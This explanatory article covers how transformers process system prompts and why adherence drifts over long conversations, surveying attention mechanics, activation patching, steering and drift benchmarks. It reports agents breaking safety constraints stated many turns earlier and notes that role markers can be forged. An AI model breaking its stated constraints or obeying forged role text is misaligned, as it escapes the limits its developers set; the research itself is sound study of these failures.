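# How transformers represent system instructions, and how that changes as the context grows

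## What is a system prompt to a transformer, and how can its influence be measured?

A system prompt is text that a developer places at the start of a language model's context, before anything the user writes, to govern the whole conversation. It can set a persona, an output format or a language, or list things the model must refuse. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything in the context so far, including the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Almost all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A standard transformer has no separate place to store instructions, so it processes the system prompt as the first part of one long text. The prompt can affect the ten-thousandth token only through the same mechanism that connects any two words in a document.

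System prompts and conversations have grown long enough for this to matter in practice. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company's published core prompt for one of its current models, is roughly 27,000 characters long in the version of 9 November, or perhaps 7,000 tokens. It contains rules on child safety and weapons as well as advice on tone. The deployed prompt is longer. The programmer Simon Willison reported in September 2026, based on Claude's own description of its context, that blocks for tools, memory and web search follow the core prompt but are not on the published page. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) puts the full prompt of Claude Fable 5 at around 25,000 words, though it relies on copies that outsiders extracted from the product. Not all prompts have grown, though. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80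 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic found that its newest models work better in its coding tool with far fewer instructions.

Context windows, the maximum length of text a model can take in at once, are much larger than any of these prompts. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so even a very long system prompt would fill only a few per cent of the window. The Opus 5 prompt mentions a reminder that Anthropic can append to a user's message, which "helps Claude keep its instructions over long conversations". The reminder is meant to counter instruction drift, a measured fall in adherence to the system prompt as a conversation or output gets longer.

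### From messages to one sequence

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and content. The model takes a sequence of tokens instead, so a chat template, a small formatting script that comes with the model, joins the messages into one sequence and adds markers showing where each role begins and ends. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for open models, describes the resulting chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

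Suppose the system prompt is "Answer only in French" and the user asks what to see in London. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the template for Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The template produces a start-of-text marker, then a header containing the word "system", the instruction, and an end-of-turn marker. A header containing "user" comes next, followed by the question and another end-of-turn marker. The sequence ends with a header containing "assistant", and the model continues from there. Hugging Face explains that without that last header, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

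After the model replies, the application appends the next user message and the sequence grows. In Anthropic's API, earlier turns stay in the context in full, according to the company's *Context windows*. But its chat products summarise earlier messages when a conversation nears the context limit.

The markers have no built-in meaning, and each model learns its own convention from examples. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model but with different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's.

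The rest of a standard transformer doesn't treat system tokens specially either. The model looks up every token in one table of vectors, the embedding table, so the word "French" starts out as the same vector whether a developer or a user typed it. Information about position is either added to that vector or enters later, inside the attention computation. Wu and colleagues write that the layers above process every token "equally". *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that position encodes where a token is, not who wrote it, and that role markers can be forged because they are ordinary vocabulary items.

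A model can learn to give system text more weight, and developers train for this. Anthropic tells developers in *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* that system instructions take precedence when they conflict with a user's. But a model may learn a different rule from the one intended. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes fine-tuned models that favored whatever text was nearest the beginning, and that failed when harmless filler came before the key instruction. Some experimental designs build the role into the embeddings. Wu and colleagues add a learned role vector to every token's embedding, and *ASIDE* (2025) embeds instruction tokens and data tokens differently. The findings in the rest of this section concern the standard design.

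### Inside the network

After the embedding step, each token of "Answer only in French" has a vector at its own position. In Pythia-1b, a small open research model, that vector has 2,048 numbers and passes through 16 layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives the usual description, in which each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back. Each layer has two kinds of component. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time, while attention heads read from the current position and all earlier ones. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if anything about the French instruction reaches token 5,000 inside the network, an attention head must have carried it there.

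A head does this with three learned matrices. At the current position t it multiplies the residual stream (after a normalisation step) by one matrix to get a query, q(t). At every position j up to and including t, it uses the other two matrices to get a key, k(j), and a value, v(j). In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, lightly simplified, the rest is:

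s(t, j) = q(t) · k(j) / √d

α(t, j) = exp s(t, j) / Σᵢ exp s(t, i), where i runs from 1 to t

output(t) = Σⱼ α(t, j) v(j)

d is the length of the query and key vectors. The first line scores how well the current query matches each key. The second, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third averages the values using those weights, and another matrix maps the result back into the residual stream at position t.

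Because the attention weights add up to 1, the system prompt shares that total with every new token. If all scores were equal, a 20-token system prompt's share would fall from 20 per cent at position 100 to 0.4 per cent (20/5,000) at position 5,000, an effect called dilution. This calculation is a baseline rather than a prediction, because the weights in real heads are far from uniform, and a head whose queries match the prompt's keys well can keep giving the prompt a large share.

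After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the current position by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. At the start of the reply about London, the instruction has worked if "Vous" has a higher logit than "You".

The model's stored representation of the system prompt doesn't change as the context grows, because of the causal mask. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes this mask as restricting each position to itself and earlier positions. If the prompt says "Answer only in French", nothing a user types later can alter the residual stream at "French" in any layer. Software that runs these models therefore computes the keys and values for each position once and keeps them in the key-value cache. Attention from token 5,000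 uses the same stored keys and values for the instruction as attention from token 50 did. The two differ in the query, the distance to the instruction, and the number of other tokens in the softmax.

Commercial prompt caching uses the same property across requests. Anthropic can reuse its work on the beginning of a conversation only if that beginning matches an earlier request byte for byte. Editing the system prompt invalidates the cache for everything after it, as one would expect from the mask, because every later position may have attended to the old wording.

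If a model stops answering in French, the stored instruction is still intact in the cache, so something must have changed in how later positions read it or in what else they read. The model also encodes the instruction before it processes any question, so it has to work out what the instruction requires in a particular case at later positions. The position holding "Answer" cannot encode that the language is French, because that word comes later. The first positions that can hold the whole instruction are its final word and the markers that follow.

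### Three routes to token 5,000

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) separates the information about a prompt that remains in the hidden state from the information that appears in the generated text, and divides the hidden-state information into two parts. An instruction such as "Answer only in French" can therefore affect token 5,000 by three routes.

On the direct path, an attention head at position 5,000 attends to the cached keys and values of the prompt tokens. On the relay path, it attends to a token after the prompt, say token 300, whose residual stream already contains some information about the instruction. Relay needs at least two layers, because in the first layer the later token's key and value come from its embedding and are the same whatever the prompt was. With more layers, the information can pass through several intermediate tokens.

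The text path needs no trace of the instruction inside the network. By token 5,000 the model may have written thousands of words of French, and someone who had never seen the system prompt could predict from them that the next word will probably be French. The difference between relay and text is subtle because both go through token 300. If that token is "bonjour", the fact that it is a French word belongs to the text path. Relay covers only what the token's hidden state holds because of the prompt, beyond what the visible words would have produced on their own.

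In ordinary use the three routes are tangled together. Two different system prompts lead to two different replies, and any later difference inside the model might be a memory of the prompt or just a reaction to different text. The remedy is to hold the text fixed. Xiang puts two prompts in front of the same human-written continuation and subtracts the hidden states at matching points. The result is the prompt offset, and with identical words in both runs it can come only from the direct and relay paths. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) applies the same logic to outputs. It takes a fixed response y and compares the log probability of each token under two versions of the context:

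δ(t) = log p(y(t) | context A, earlier response) − log p(y(t) | context B, earlier response)

The sum of these differences over the response is the total change in its log probability. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) likewise compares the token-by-token probabilities a model assigns to the same poems under different prompts.

Fixing the text removes the text path by design, and that path may carry most of the influence of an instruction like "Answer only in French". The fixed continuation can also be one the model would never have written, such as a long English article after an instruction to write in French. A model can therefore show a small prompt offset at token 5,000 and still answer in perfect French.

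### Present is not the same as used

A hidden state can contain the information that the prompt asked for French even if nothing later in the computation depends on it. In an extreme case reported by Xiang, a linear method could still detect a one-character change in the prompt from the hidden state 512 tokens later in a Qwen2.5-0.5B network with random weights, which has learned nothing and so cannot use the information to follow an instruction. The change could not be detected this way in the trained network.

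The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides methods for studying networks into those that observe and those that intervene. The distinction matters here because observation alone rarely shows whether a network uses the information it contains.

The simplest quantity to observe is attention mass on the prompt, which Li and colleagues define as the sum of one head's attention weights from the current token to all system-prompt tokens, a number between 0 and 1. A large attention mass doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the value vectors being weighted may contain little relevant content. The measure also leaves out any influence that reaches the current token through the relay path.

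Probing means training a simple classifier on hidden states, for example to distinguish runs with the French instruction from runs with a German one. If the classifier succeeds on examples it has not seen, the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it. Unless the rest of the text is the same in both sets of runs, the classifier may also only be detecting which language the model has been writing.

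Logit attribution measures influence closer to the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the final logits into contributions from each head and MLP, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) sets out, and see which ones raised the logit for "Vous" relative to "You". The method counts only what each component writes directly towards the output. A head that recognises the instruction early and passes the result to other heads therefore gets little or no credit, even if it is necessary.

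Researchers can measure influence by changing part of the model's computation and observing the result. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model once with the French instruction and once with the German one, then repeats one run with a single activation copied from the other. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this repeat as a third forward pass. If the reply switches language, that activation has a causal effect in that setting. An unchanged reply is weaker evidence that the activation has no effect, since another route may carry the same information. A related technique alters the attention pattern. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) changes a small number of entries in the attention matrix, and the same idea can be used to block the direct path from the prompt to late tokens by setting those tokens' attention weights on the prompt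 to zero.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. The vector might be the average difference between hidden states with and without the French instruction. If the model then writes French with no instruction in its context, that direction is sufficient to produce the behaviour. This doesn't show whether the model relies on the same direction when it processes a real instruction, and adding a large enough vector can force behaviour that the network would never produce on its own.

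Behavioural tests examine only a model's output. Li and colleagues give a model the system prompt "Always reply in French", let a conversation run, insert a fixed test question at a chosen round, and use a language detector to estimate the probability that the answer is French. This measures what a developer cares about, and it works on closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot see. It cannot tell the routes apart, because a French answer counts the same whichever route produced it. One way to narrow down the routes is to delete the system prompt from a finished transcript and let the model continue, because any French that remains cannot have come through the direct or relay path.

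## Do models follow system prompts less as the context grows?

Models usually follow system prompts less as the context grows, but the size of the decline varies widely. In some experiments, adherence falls by a few percentage points over fifty turns, while in others most of the prompted behaviour disappears within fourteen replies. Much of this variation comes from what fills the context, and length alone predicts the decline poorly.

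### The 2024 benchmark

The test with the French instruction and the question about London comes from a benchmark Li and colleagues built in 2024. They wrote 100 system prompts in five categories: answering in multiple-choice form, playing a character, following a set format, remembering certain facts, and speaking a particular language. A short program scores each answer from 0 to 1.

Two copies of the same chatbot, with different system prompts, talk to each other for eight rounds. To score a round, the researchers wait until the conversation has finished, then replace the simulated user's message in that round with a test question. This way, the question can't remind the model of its instructions during the conversation.

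In 200 conversations between randomly paired copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, the tested copy's score for following its own system prompt fell gradually over the rounds. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Li and colleagues then scored the tested copy against the *other* speaker's system prompt and found that this score rose over the rounds. For example, a chatbot told to speak French would tend to speak less French and become more joyful when talking to one told to be joyful. They also tested a simulated user with an empty system prompt and concluded that the user's instructions did not account for the drift.

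These conversations were short by present standards, since Llama 2 models have a window of only 4,096 tokens. Some of the test questions were also written to encourage the model to break its instruction. Li and colleagues suspected that falling attention to the prompt caused the decline, which a later section discusses.

### Current models

Models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. A prompt told each model to play a student with ADHD chatting with a friend about the school day. Another model played the friend, asking follow-up questions and keeping the conversation on lectures, group work and homework. After every four turns, four judge models that hadn't seen the persona prompt rated the latest stretch of the conversation on an 18-item clinical questionnaire. The total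 score ranges from 0 to 54, and higher scores mean more visible symptoms.

In 200 conversations without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. The fitted curve falls by about 2.4 points per rating after the second rating, which implies a drop of roughly 8 points between the first and second ratings. The score was still falling when the conversations ended.

That is a large effect, but for a demanding kind of instruction. The friend's questions don't require the student to mention a symptom, and a student who has already described losing the homework has less reason to bring it up again, so part of the fall may come from the student having less left to say. Leins and colleagues also left out mild and default personas because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. That work also found that models kept giving persona-consistent answers when asked directly,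 even as they showed less of the persona in their spontaneous behaviour.

*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports a similar gap in conversations about generating ideas, where models could restate constraints they were breaking. Since the models could still retrieve these constraints, drift doesn't necessarily mean that an instruction has become unreadable.

### Distance, turns and earlier replies

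As the context of an ordinary chat grows, several things change at once. The system prompt is more tokens and more turns away from the current position. More instructions may be in force, some of which compete, and the topic may have moved on to something the prompt doesn't obviously apply to. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) draws a related distinction for agents between a long context, measured in tokens, and a long horizon, measured in the number of decisions a task requires.

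Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, separate some of these by using ready-made conversations. They give an instruction in the first user message, pad the conversation with question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset, and put a test prompt at turn 10, 25 or 50. The 28 instructions include using bullet points, starting every reply with "Indeed", and never using the letter q. Half of the test prompts tempt the model to break the instruction, such as asking what colour grass is after a ban on the word "green".

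Because the model did not write the earlier replies, the researchers can rewrite all of them to follow the instruction, rewrite all of them to break it, or leave them as they are. They also vary whether the instruction appears in no message, in the first one only, or in every user message. For Llama 3 70B, the larger of the two Llama models they tested, the percentage of answers that followed the instruction was:

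| Earlier replies | Instruction appears in | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | no message | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.4 |
| Unaltered | first message | 62.5 | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| Unaltered | every message | 74.6 | 63.9 | 60.7 |
| All break it | no message | 17.1 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| All break it | first message | 58.9 | 31.1 | 16.1 |
| All break it | every message | 75.7 | 53.2 | 31.4 |
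| All follow it | no message | 50.7 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| All follow it | first message | 83.2 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
| All follow it | every message | 91.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 |

With unaltered replies and no instruction, about 35 per cent of answers avoid the letter q by accident. An instruction in the first message raised that share by 25 points at turn 10 and by 14 points at turn 50.

Distance from the instruction does not explain this decline. Repeating the instruction in every user message puts a copy right before the answer, but with unaltered replies, compliance still falls by 14 points between turns 10 and 50, compared with 13 when the instruction appears only once. For Gemma 2 27B, a Google model in the same study, compliance falls by 14 points in both cases. Repetition raises both models' compliance at every length but doesn't slow the decline.

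Whether the earlier replies follow the instruction matters much more. If they all break it, compliance falls from 59 to 16 per cent, and if they all follow it, compliance falls only from 83 to 78. The unaltered condition is also skewed towards non-compliance, because few ordinary replies start with "Indeed" or use bullet points, so each added turn is probably another example of ignoring the instruction. A chat in which the model has followed its instructions so far is more like the compliant condition, where the four models lost between 5 and 14 points over the same stretch.

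The number of turns doesn't explain how often models follow the instruction any better than the number of tokens does. Robinette and colleagues also padded conversations with everyday dialogue, which has shorter messages than their questions and answers. Fifty turns of dialogue average 2,787 tokens, compared with 2,331 for 25 turns of questions and answers. With unaltered replies, Llama 3 70B followed the instruction in 61 per cent of conversations with 50 turns of dialogue and 53 per cent of those with 25 turns of questions and answers. The other three models also did at least as well with the dialogue. Perhaps short conversational replies break fewer of the instructions.

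All of these results come from models released in 2024 and contexts under about 5,000 tokens. Robinette and colleagues put the instructions in user messages and tested no system prompts, so their results provide little evidence about how much extra weight, if any, models give to system text.

Models can perform worse when a task is split over several turns, even if the material stays the same. One task in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) is to summarise a set of documents in at most 300 words. Models mostly kept to the limit when they received everything in a single message, but often failed to when the documents arrived two at a time over several turns. The multi-turn version also contains the model's own interim summaries, so it adds text as well as turns. *@skills* (2026) cites an average performance drop of 39 per cent in multi-turn conversations compared with single-turn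 versions of the same tasks, but that figure covers task performance in general, not just instruction-following.

### Within one long answer

Adherence can also decline without any further turns. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to copy a meaningless text while applying a table of rules, each replacing one word with another. A program checked each replacement and recorded its position in the answer, giving 642,430 trials from 2,958 requests. The model followed 37 to 38 rules with 95 per cent accuracy. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number of rules it could follow at that accuracy fell to 18 or 19.

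Two limits describe how length matters. Let v be the length of the text in words and s the position of a word in the answer. Kutomanov works with the logit of a correct replacement, here the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and the part of it that depends on v and s is close to

min{ μ(v), λ + κ log₂ s }, with κ = −2.67

The first term is a volume limit, which applies from the start of the answer. It is about the same for all texts up to roughly 270 words, after which each doubling of the text lowers it by 1.6, dividing the odds of a correct replacement by five. The second term is a positional limit, which divides those odds by about 14 with each doubling of the position. The lower term determines the result, apart from some smoothing where the two meet. Results for a very long text are therefore worse at the start of the answer, but deep into the answer the total length hardly matters.

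This experiment has no later user messages, change of topic or rival instructions, so drift doesn't require any of them. But it doesn't isolate the effect of token distance, because as the answer grows and the rules get further away, the model's own output also accumulates, including its errors. The model must also keep its place in the source text, which an instruction such as "Answer only in French" doesn't require. Kutomanov's survey of earlier work describes a more natural case in LongGenBench, a benchmark that asks for texts of 16,000 tokens or more with required facts at particular places. In that benchmark, departures from the instructions became noticeable after about 4,000 tokens of output.

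### More instructions at once

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) varied the number of constraints in 50-turn conversations. They took the constraints from real chats ("All responses must be snarky" is one) and let each model write its own replies. They tested ten open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A turn counts as a success only if the reply satisfies every constraint in force.

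With a single constraint, average accuracy fell by 26 per cent between the first turn and the last. With three constraints from the start it fell by 38 per cent, and with up to three added one at a time, by 63 per cent. Part of the 63 per cent drop comes from the increase in constraints, since those conversations start with only one. But once the third had been added, accuracy was lower than in conversations that had three from the start, so adding them gradually also reduces accuracy. Gemini did better, losing up to 12 per cent with a single constraint, 25 per cent with three from the start, and 40 per cent when they were added one at a time.

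Canaverde and colleagues also ran conversations in which a new constraint replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level after each change, even at turn 41, but then fell faster than it had at the beginning. A long context therefore doesn't seem to stop a model from following a new instruction. This is in tension with Robinette and colleagues' finding that an instruction becomes less effective when it is repeated. The results may differ because each repeated instruction in Robinette and colleagues' conversations follows replies that ignored that same instruction, whereas the earlier replies in SEQUOR were written under a different one.

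A judge model does the scoring, and it wrongly rejects 11.5 per cent of compliant answers. Kutomanov objects that this is as large as the decline of "more than 11%" that the study's summary of results gives for a single constraint, though the average decline over all models was 26 per cent. Kutomanov also objects that the data don't show whether the judge's error grows with the conversation. The recovery after each replacement counts against that worry, because a steadily growing error would lower the scores for new constraints too. The researchers also dropped the oldest turns when a conversation outgrew a model's window, so some models may have lost the original instruction altogether. That can't explain the decline in conversations that mixed additions and replacements, where every active constraint lay within the last 15 turns and accuracy still fell by 27 per cent on average.

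Models follow instructions less reliably when given more of them, even in a single exchange. Kutomanov reports that on IFScale, a benchmark that asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified words, the best of 20 models included 68 per cent of the words when given all 500. Kutomanov's survey also describes an experiment in which Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost no answer was free of violations, whether the rules were in the system prompt or in the user's message. A developer who adds rules to a system prompt as a product grows may therefore see adherence fall even if conversations stay short.

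### Competing instructions, and drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that when a user keeps asking for things that contradict the system prompt, adherence levels off rather than getting worse without limit. Their system prompt tells the model to rewrite a passage in exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone, within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user asks for a more conversational style, then a personal anecdote, then stronger departures from the instructions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B.

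They measured drift against a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which reads the same history. If q is the tested model's probability distribution over next tokens at turn t and p is GPT-4.1's, the divergence is

D(t) = Σ q(y) log [ q(y) / p(y) ], summed over tokens y

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. D fluctuated around a level specific to each model and did not keep growing. To estimate that level, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

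D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

A negative b means high values tend to fall back, and the expected change is zero at a level of −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B, the fit gives b = −1.05 and a level of about 14.8. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a restoring force.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because readings that scatter at random around a fixed average also give a b of about −1, and a slow rise hidden in the scatter would still give a negative b. The data do show that there was no runaway growth over eight turns.

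D also measures compliance only indirectly. It stays flat if the tested model and GPT-4.1 drift in the same direction, and a Llama model may differ from GPT-4.1 in style from the first turn. The paper also gives conflicting values for GPT-4.1's own divergence: below 0.05, about 0.7, and 1.8. A second experiment gives more persuasive evidence about compliance. The models played customers of a shop or an airline, and a judge's ratings of how well they kept to their assigned goals stayed stable or improved slightly.

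*Models Recall What They Violate* also reports a plateau, with adherence under pressure levelling off after the second turn. Leins and colleagues found scores still falling at turn 28, but they don't see this as a contradiction. Their explanation is that a customer trying to change a flight is reminded of that goal by nearly every message, whereas nobody in the school-day chats restated the persona. They did not test this, but if it is right, adherence depends partly on whether the current topic still calls for the instruction. Drift doesn't require a change of subject, since the friend in the school-day chats kept to the same few topics throughout. None of these experiments varies the topic while holding length, number of turns and instructions fixed.

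### Long agent runs

An agent that edits files or operates software can receive a constraint long before it reaches the action that the constraint forbids. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which an agent breaks a safety constraint stated many turns earlier, without anyone trying to trick it. GPT-5.5 did this at a rate of 11.5 per cent.

A failure rate for whole runs is different from a decline in adherence. Suppose h(t) is the chance that the agent breaks the constraint at step t, having kept it until then. The chance that it gets through n steps without a violation is

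(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

If h, the risk per step, stays constant at 0.12 per cent, the agent will break the constraint in about 11 per cent of 100-step runs, even without drift. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that a violation eventually happens with probability one if h(t) always stays above some sequence of numbers whose sum grows without limit. Whether the risk rises or just persists makes little difference to a developer, but it matters for explaining what happens inside the model, because only a rising h would mean that the prompt's influence is weakening.

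*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) offers some evidence that models get worse at retaining constraints as the context fills up. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers more than 3,100 agent runs with several families of models. A judge model classified the failures, and the researchers checked its verdicts against human ones. Early planning mistakes also carried over into later actions, so a violation late in a run can originate many steps earlier.

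## In what form does a model hold an instruction it has read?

A transformer holds an instruction in more than one form. It caches keys and values at the instruction's words, and by the end of the instruction it has often also built a compact summary. This summary can guide a short answer even when the words themselves are gone, but it is less clear whether it is enough for a long answer. Most of the evidence comes from short prompts and open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and little of it concerns system prompts specifically.

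### Copying one activation across

To find where an instruction has its effect, researchers mostly use activation patching. Suppose the clean run has the prompt "Answer only in French", the corrupted run has "Answer only in English" with the same question about London, and the measure is the logit of "Vous" minus that of "You" at the start of the reply. Each activation copied from the clean run into the corrupted run then gets a score:

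effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so patching this activation restores three quarters of the difference between the two runs. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference. The effects of different activations need not add up to 1, because several activations can carry the same information.

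Repeating this for every layer and token position gives a map of where the information sits. The experiment can discover the route between the two ends of the map, but the results at the ends are known in advance. If "French" and "English" are one token each, copying the vector for "French" before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean one, so the effect is exactly 1. Copying the vector at the final position after the last layer also gives 1, because the logits come from that vector.

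Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, mapped such a route in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made each one's description and code disagree through small changes, such as replacing "even" with "odd" in the description. When the models predicted a function's output, most of the recoverable signal was at the changed words in early layers, then at a few intermediate tokens, and finally near the end of the prompt. The middle stage shows that a few positions can hold information on its way from one word to the answer, although a changed description isn't an instruction.

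### A summary at the end of the instruction

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for a stage like this in instruction following, and asked whether a model builds its summary before it has seen the question. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. Its developers have released versions from successive stages of training, so the researchers could compare the base model, which has only learned to predict text, with one fine-tuned on example answers and one trained further on preferences between answers.

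All eight tasks have short answers. Four of them form two pairs, and the tasks in a pair apply different instructions to the same words. In one pair, the model must give an adjective's comparative or its antonym, and in the other, an animal's typical colour or whether it can fly. The remaining four tasks come from the benchmark BIG-bench and include counting objects and spotting sarcasm.

The researchers removed the instruction rather than swapping it for another. The source run contained, for example, "Given an adjective, state its antonym." followed by an adjective. In the target run, a filler token replaced the instruction. The researchers copied the residual stream at the instruction's last token, a full stop or colon, onto the filler token and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The score was the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first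 place, 1/2 for second and so on.

The patched model has no instruction words to attend to, so any recovery must come from the copied vectors. Patching particular layers clearly improved performance in every task. The causal mask prevents the vectors at the full stop from containing information about the adjective that follows, so the model had condensed the instruction before it reached the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these condensed states instruction vectors.

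One layer alone achieved much less than two together. In the flying task, patching layers 3 and 7, or 3 and 4, raised the answer's rank far more than patching any of them separately. If f is the improvement from a patch,

f(i and j together) ≥ f(i) + f(j)

Statistical tests supported this inequality, which the researchers call superadditivity, for all models and tasks. They consider linear accounts insufficient because of it. Such accounts often assume both that a network represents a concept as a direction in its hidden states and that the effects of its components on the output are additive. The first assumption held here, since a linear probe could identify the model's task from the instruction vector with over 98 per cent accuracy, across many rewordings and in the base models as well. But the effects were not additive, so a researcher who patches one layer at a time could dismiss a layer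 that matters a great deal in combination with another.

Reciprocal rank exaggerates this effect. Lifting an answer from rank 100 to rank 20 adds only 0.04 to the score, while lifting it from 100 to 2 adds 0.49, so two patches can look superadditive even if their logit gains just add up. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues found the same pattern in the logits, so the choice of score can't fully explain it. The patch itself may also contribute, because after layer 3 the filler token has no instruction words to draw on, and the following layers may degrade the copied summary until a second patch restores it. In that case, the layers would interact less strongly in an ordinary run than in the experiment.

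To see how the model uses the summary, the researchers traced attention through the 1-billion-parameter models without changing anything. They followed each head to the token it attended to most, approximated the other operations as linear around the current input, and kept the paths that placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens. More of these paths usually started at the instruction's last token than at any other token. The exception was the flying task, where most paths started at the first full stop of a two-sentence instruction: "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly ..." If this carries over to system prompts, which can run to hundreds of sentences, a model would hold many partial summaries at different positions instead of one vector for the whole prompt.

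The active heads in the first layers were almost the same for different instructions, while those in later layers differed. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that shared components in the early layers build the instruction vector, which then selects the later heads that process the query. In their view, the base model can already build the vector, but the vector selects heads only after instruction tuning. The tracing shows which heads are active under each instruction, but not whether replacing one vector with another would switch them, so the selecting role is plausible but untested. The tasks are also much simpler than most system prompts, with the instruction complete before the query begins and answers about one token long.

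### Directions for format, length and forbidden words

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, had earlier studied constraints closer to those in a real system prompt. They paired requests with and without an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for valid JSON, a structured data format. At each layer they took the residual stream h at the last token of the input and averaged the difference over many requests:

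v = average of [h(request with instruction) − h(request alone)]

During generation, a scaled copy of the vector v was added to one layer at every token position. The models tested were Phi-3 Mini, the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B.

For format instructions, models given only the bare request satisfied the constraint about 10 per cent of the time by chance. Adding the vector raised this to about 30 per cent, while written instructions without steering reached between 60 and 90 per cent. The vector therefore contains information about the constraint, but adding a single direction at one layer works much less well than writing the instruction. The vectors' content was partly recognisable when the researchers multiplied them by the unembedding matrix. The German vector favoured German words such as "die" and "im", and the JSON vector favoured opening brackets.

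The researchers could adjust the length of an answer by changing the strength of a vector for brevity. As they increased it, the plot of an imaginary film shrank from 324 words to 81 and then to 23. But averaging loses detail. For example, one instruction requires the answer to end with a particular sentence, which differs from request to request, and the averaged vector probably didn't encode any one of those sentences.

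The vector for "do not use this word" made the forbidden word *more* likely, so to suppress a word, Stolfo and colleagues had to subtract the vector for including it. The hidden state at the end of the input seems to represent the forbidden word strongly, but the vector doesn't seem to capture whatever turns the mention into a ban. Many system prompts consist largely of prohibitions, so a method that looks for one direction per instruction may miss much of what those prompts do.

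*Patches of Nonlinearity* finds the summary earlier, at the end of the instruction, where it cannot yet contain anything from the request. It also finds pairs of layers whose combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that steering at a single layer underestimates how much the summary contains.

### Which weights produce the summary

Activation patching shows where information has an effect, but the component it identifies may only be passing on a signal created elsewhere. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore copied weights instead. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They kept the input the same and copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the tuned model into the base model.

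They computed an instruction vector from the tuned model by the same kind of averaged difference that Stolfo and colleagues used. F is the similarity between a model's hidden state at a chosen layer and position and this vector. The score for a component c is

[F(base model with tuned weights for c) − F(base model)] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)]

This is the same fraction as in activation patching, with the tuned model in the place of the clean run.

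For an instruction to write only in capitals, activation patching mainly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly picked out neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons create the signal, middle heads gather it and pass it on, and late neurons turn it into output. The heads also attended far more to the instruction's words in the tuned model than in the base model, which is consistent with their reading the instruction rather than storing it.

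The same division of labour appeared for five other constraints, including avoiding commas and adding a title, but the components overlapped little. Restoring the 2,000 early neurons found for one constraint usually produced the strongest recovery for that constraint. Instruction tuning therefore doesn't seem to create a single general component for following instructions. Early neurons can be partly specific to a constraint even though early heads in OLMo-2 are shared, since heads and neurons can divide the work differently.

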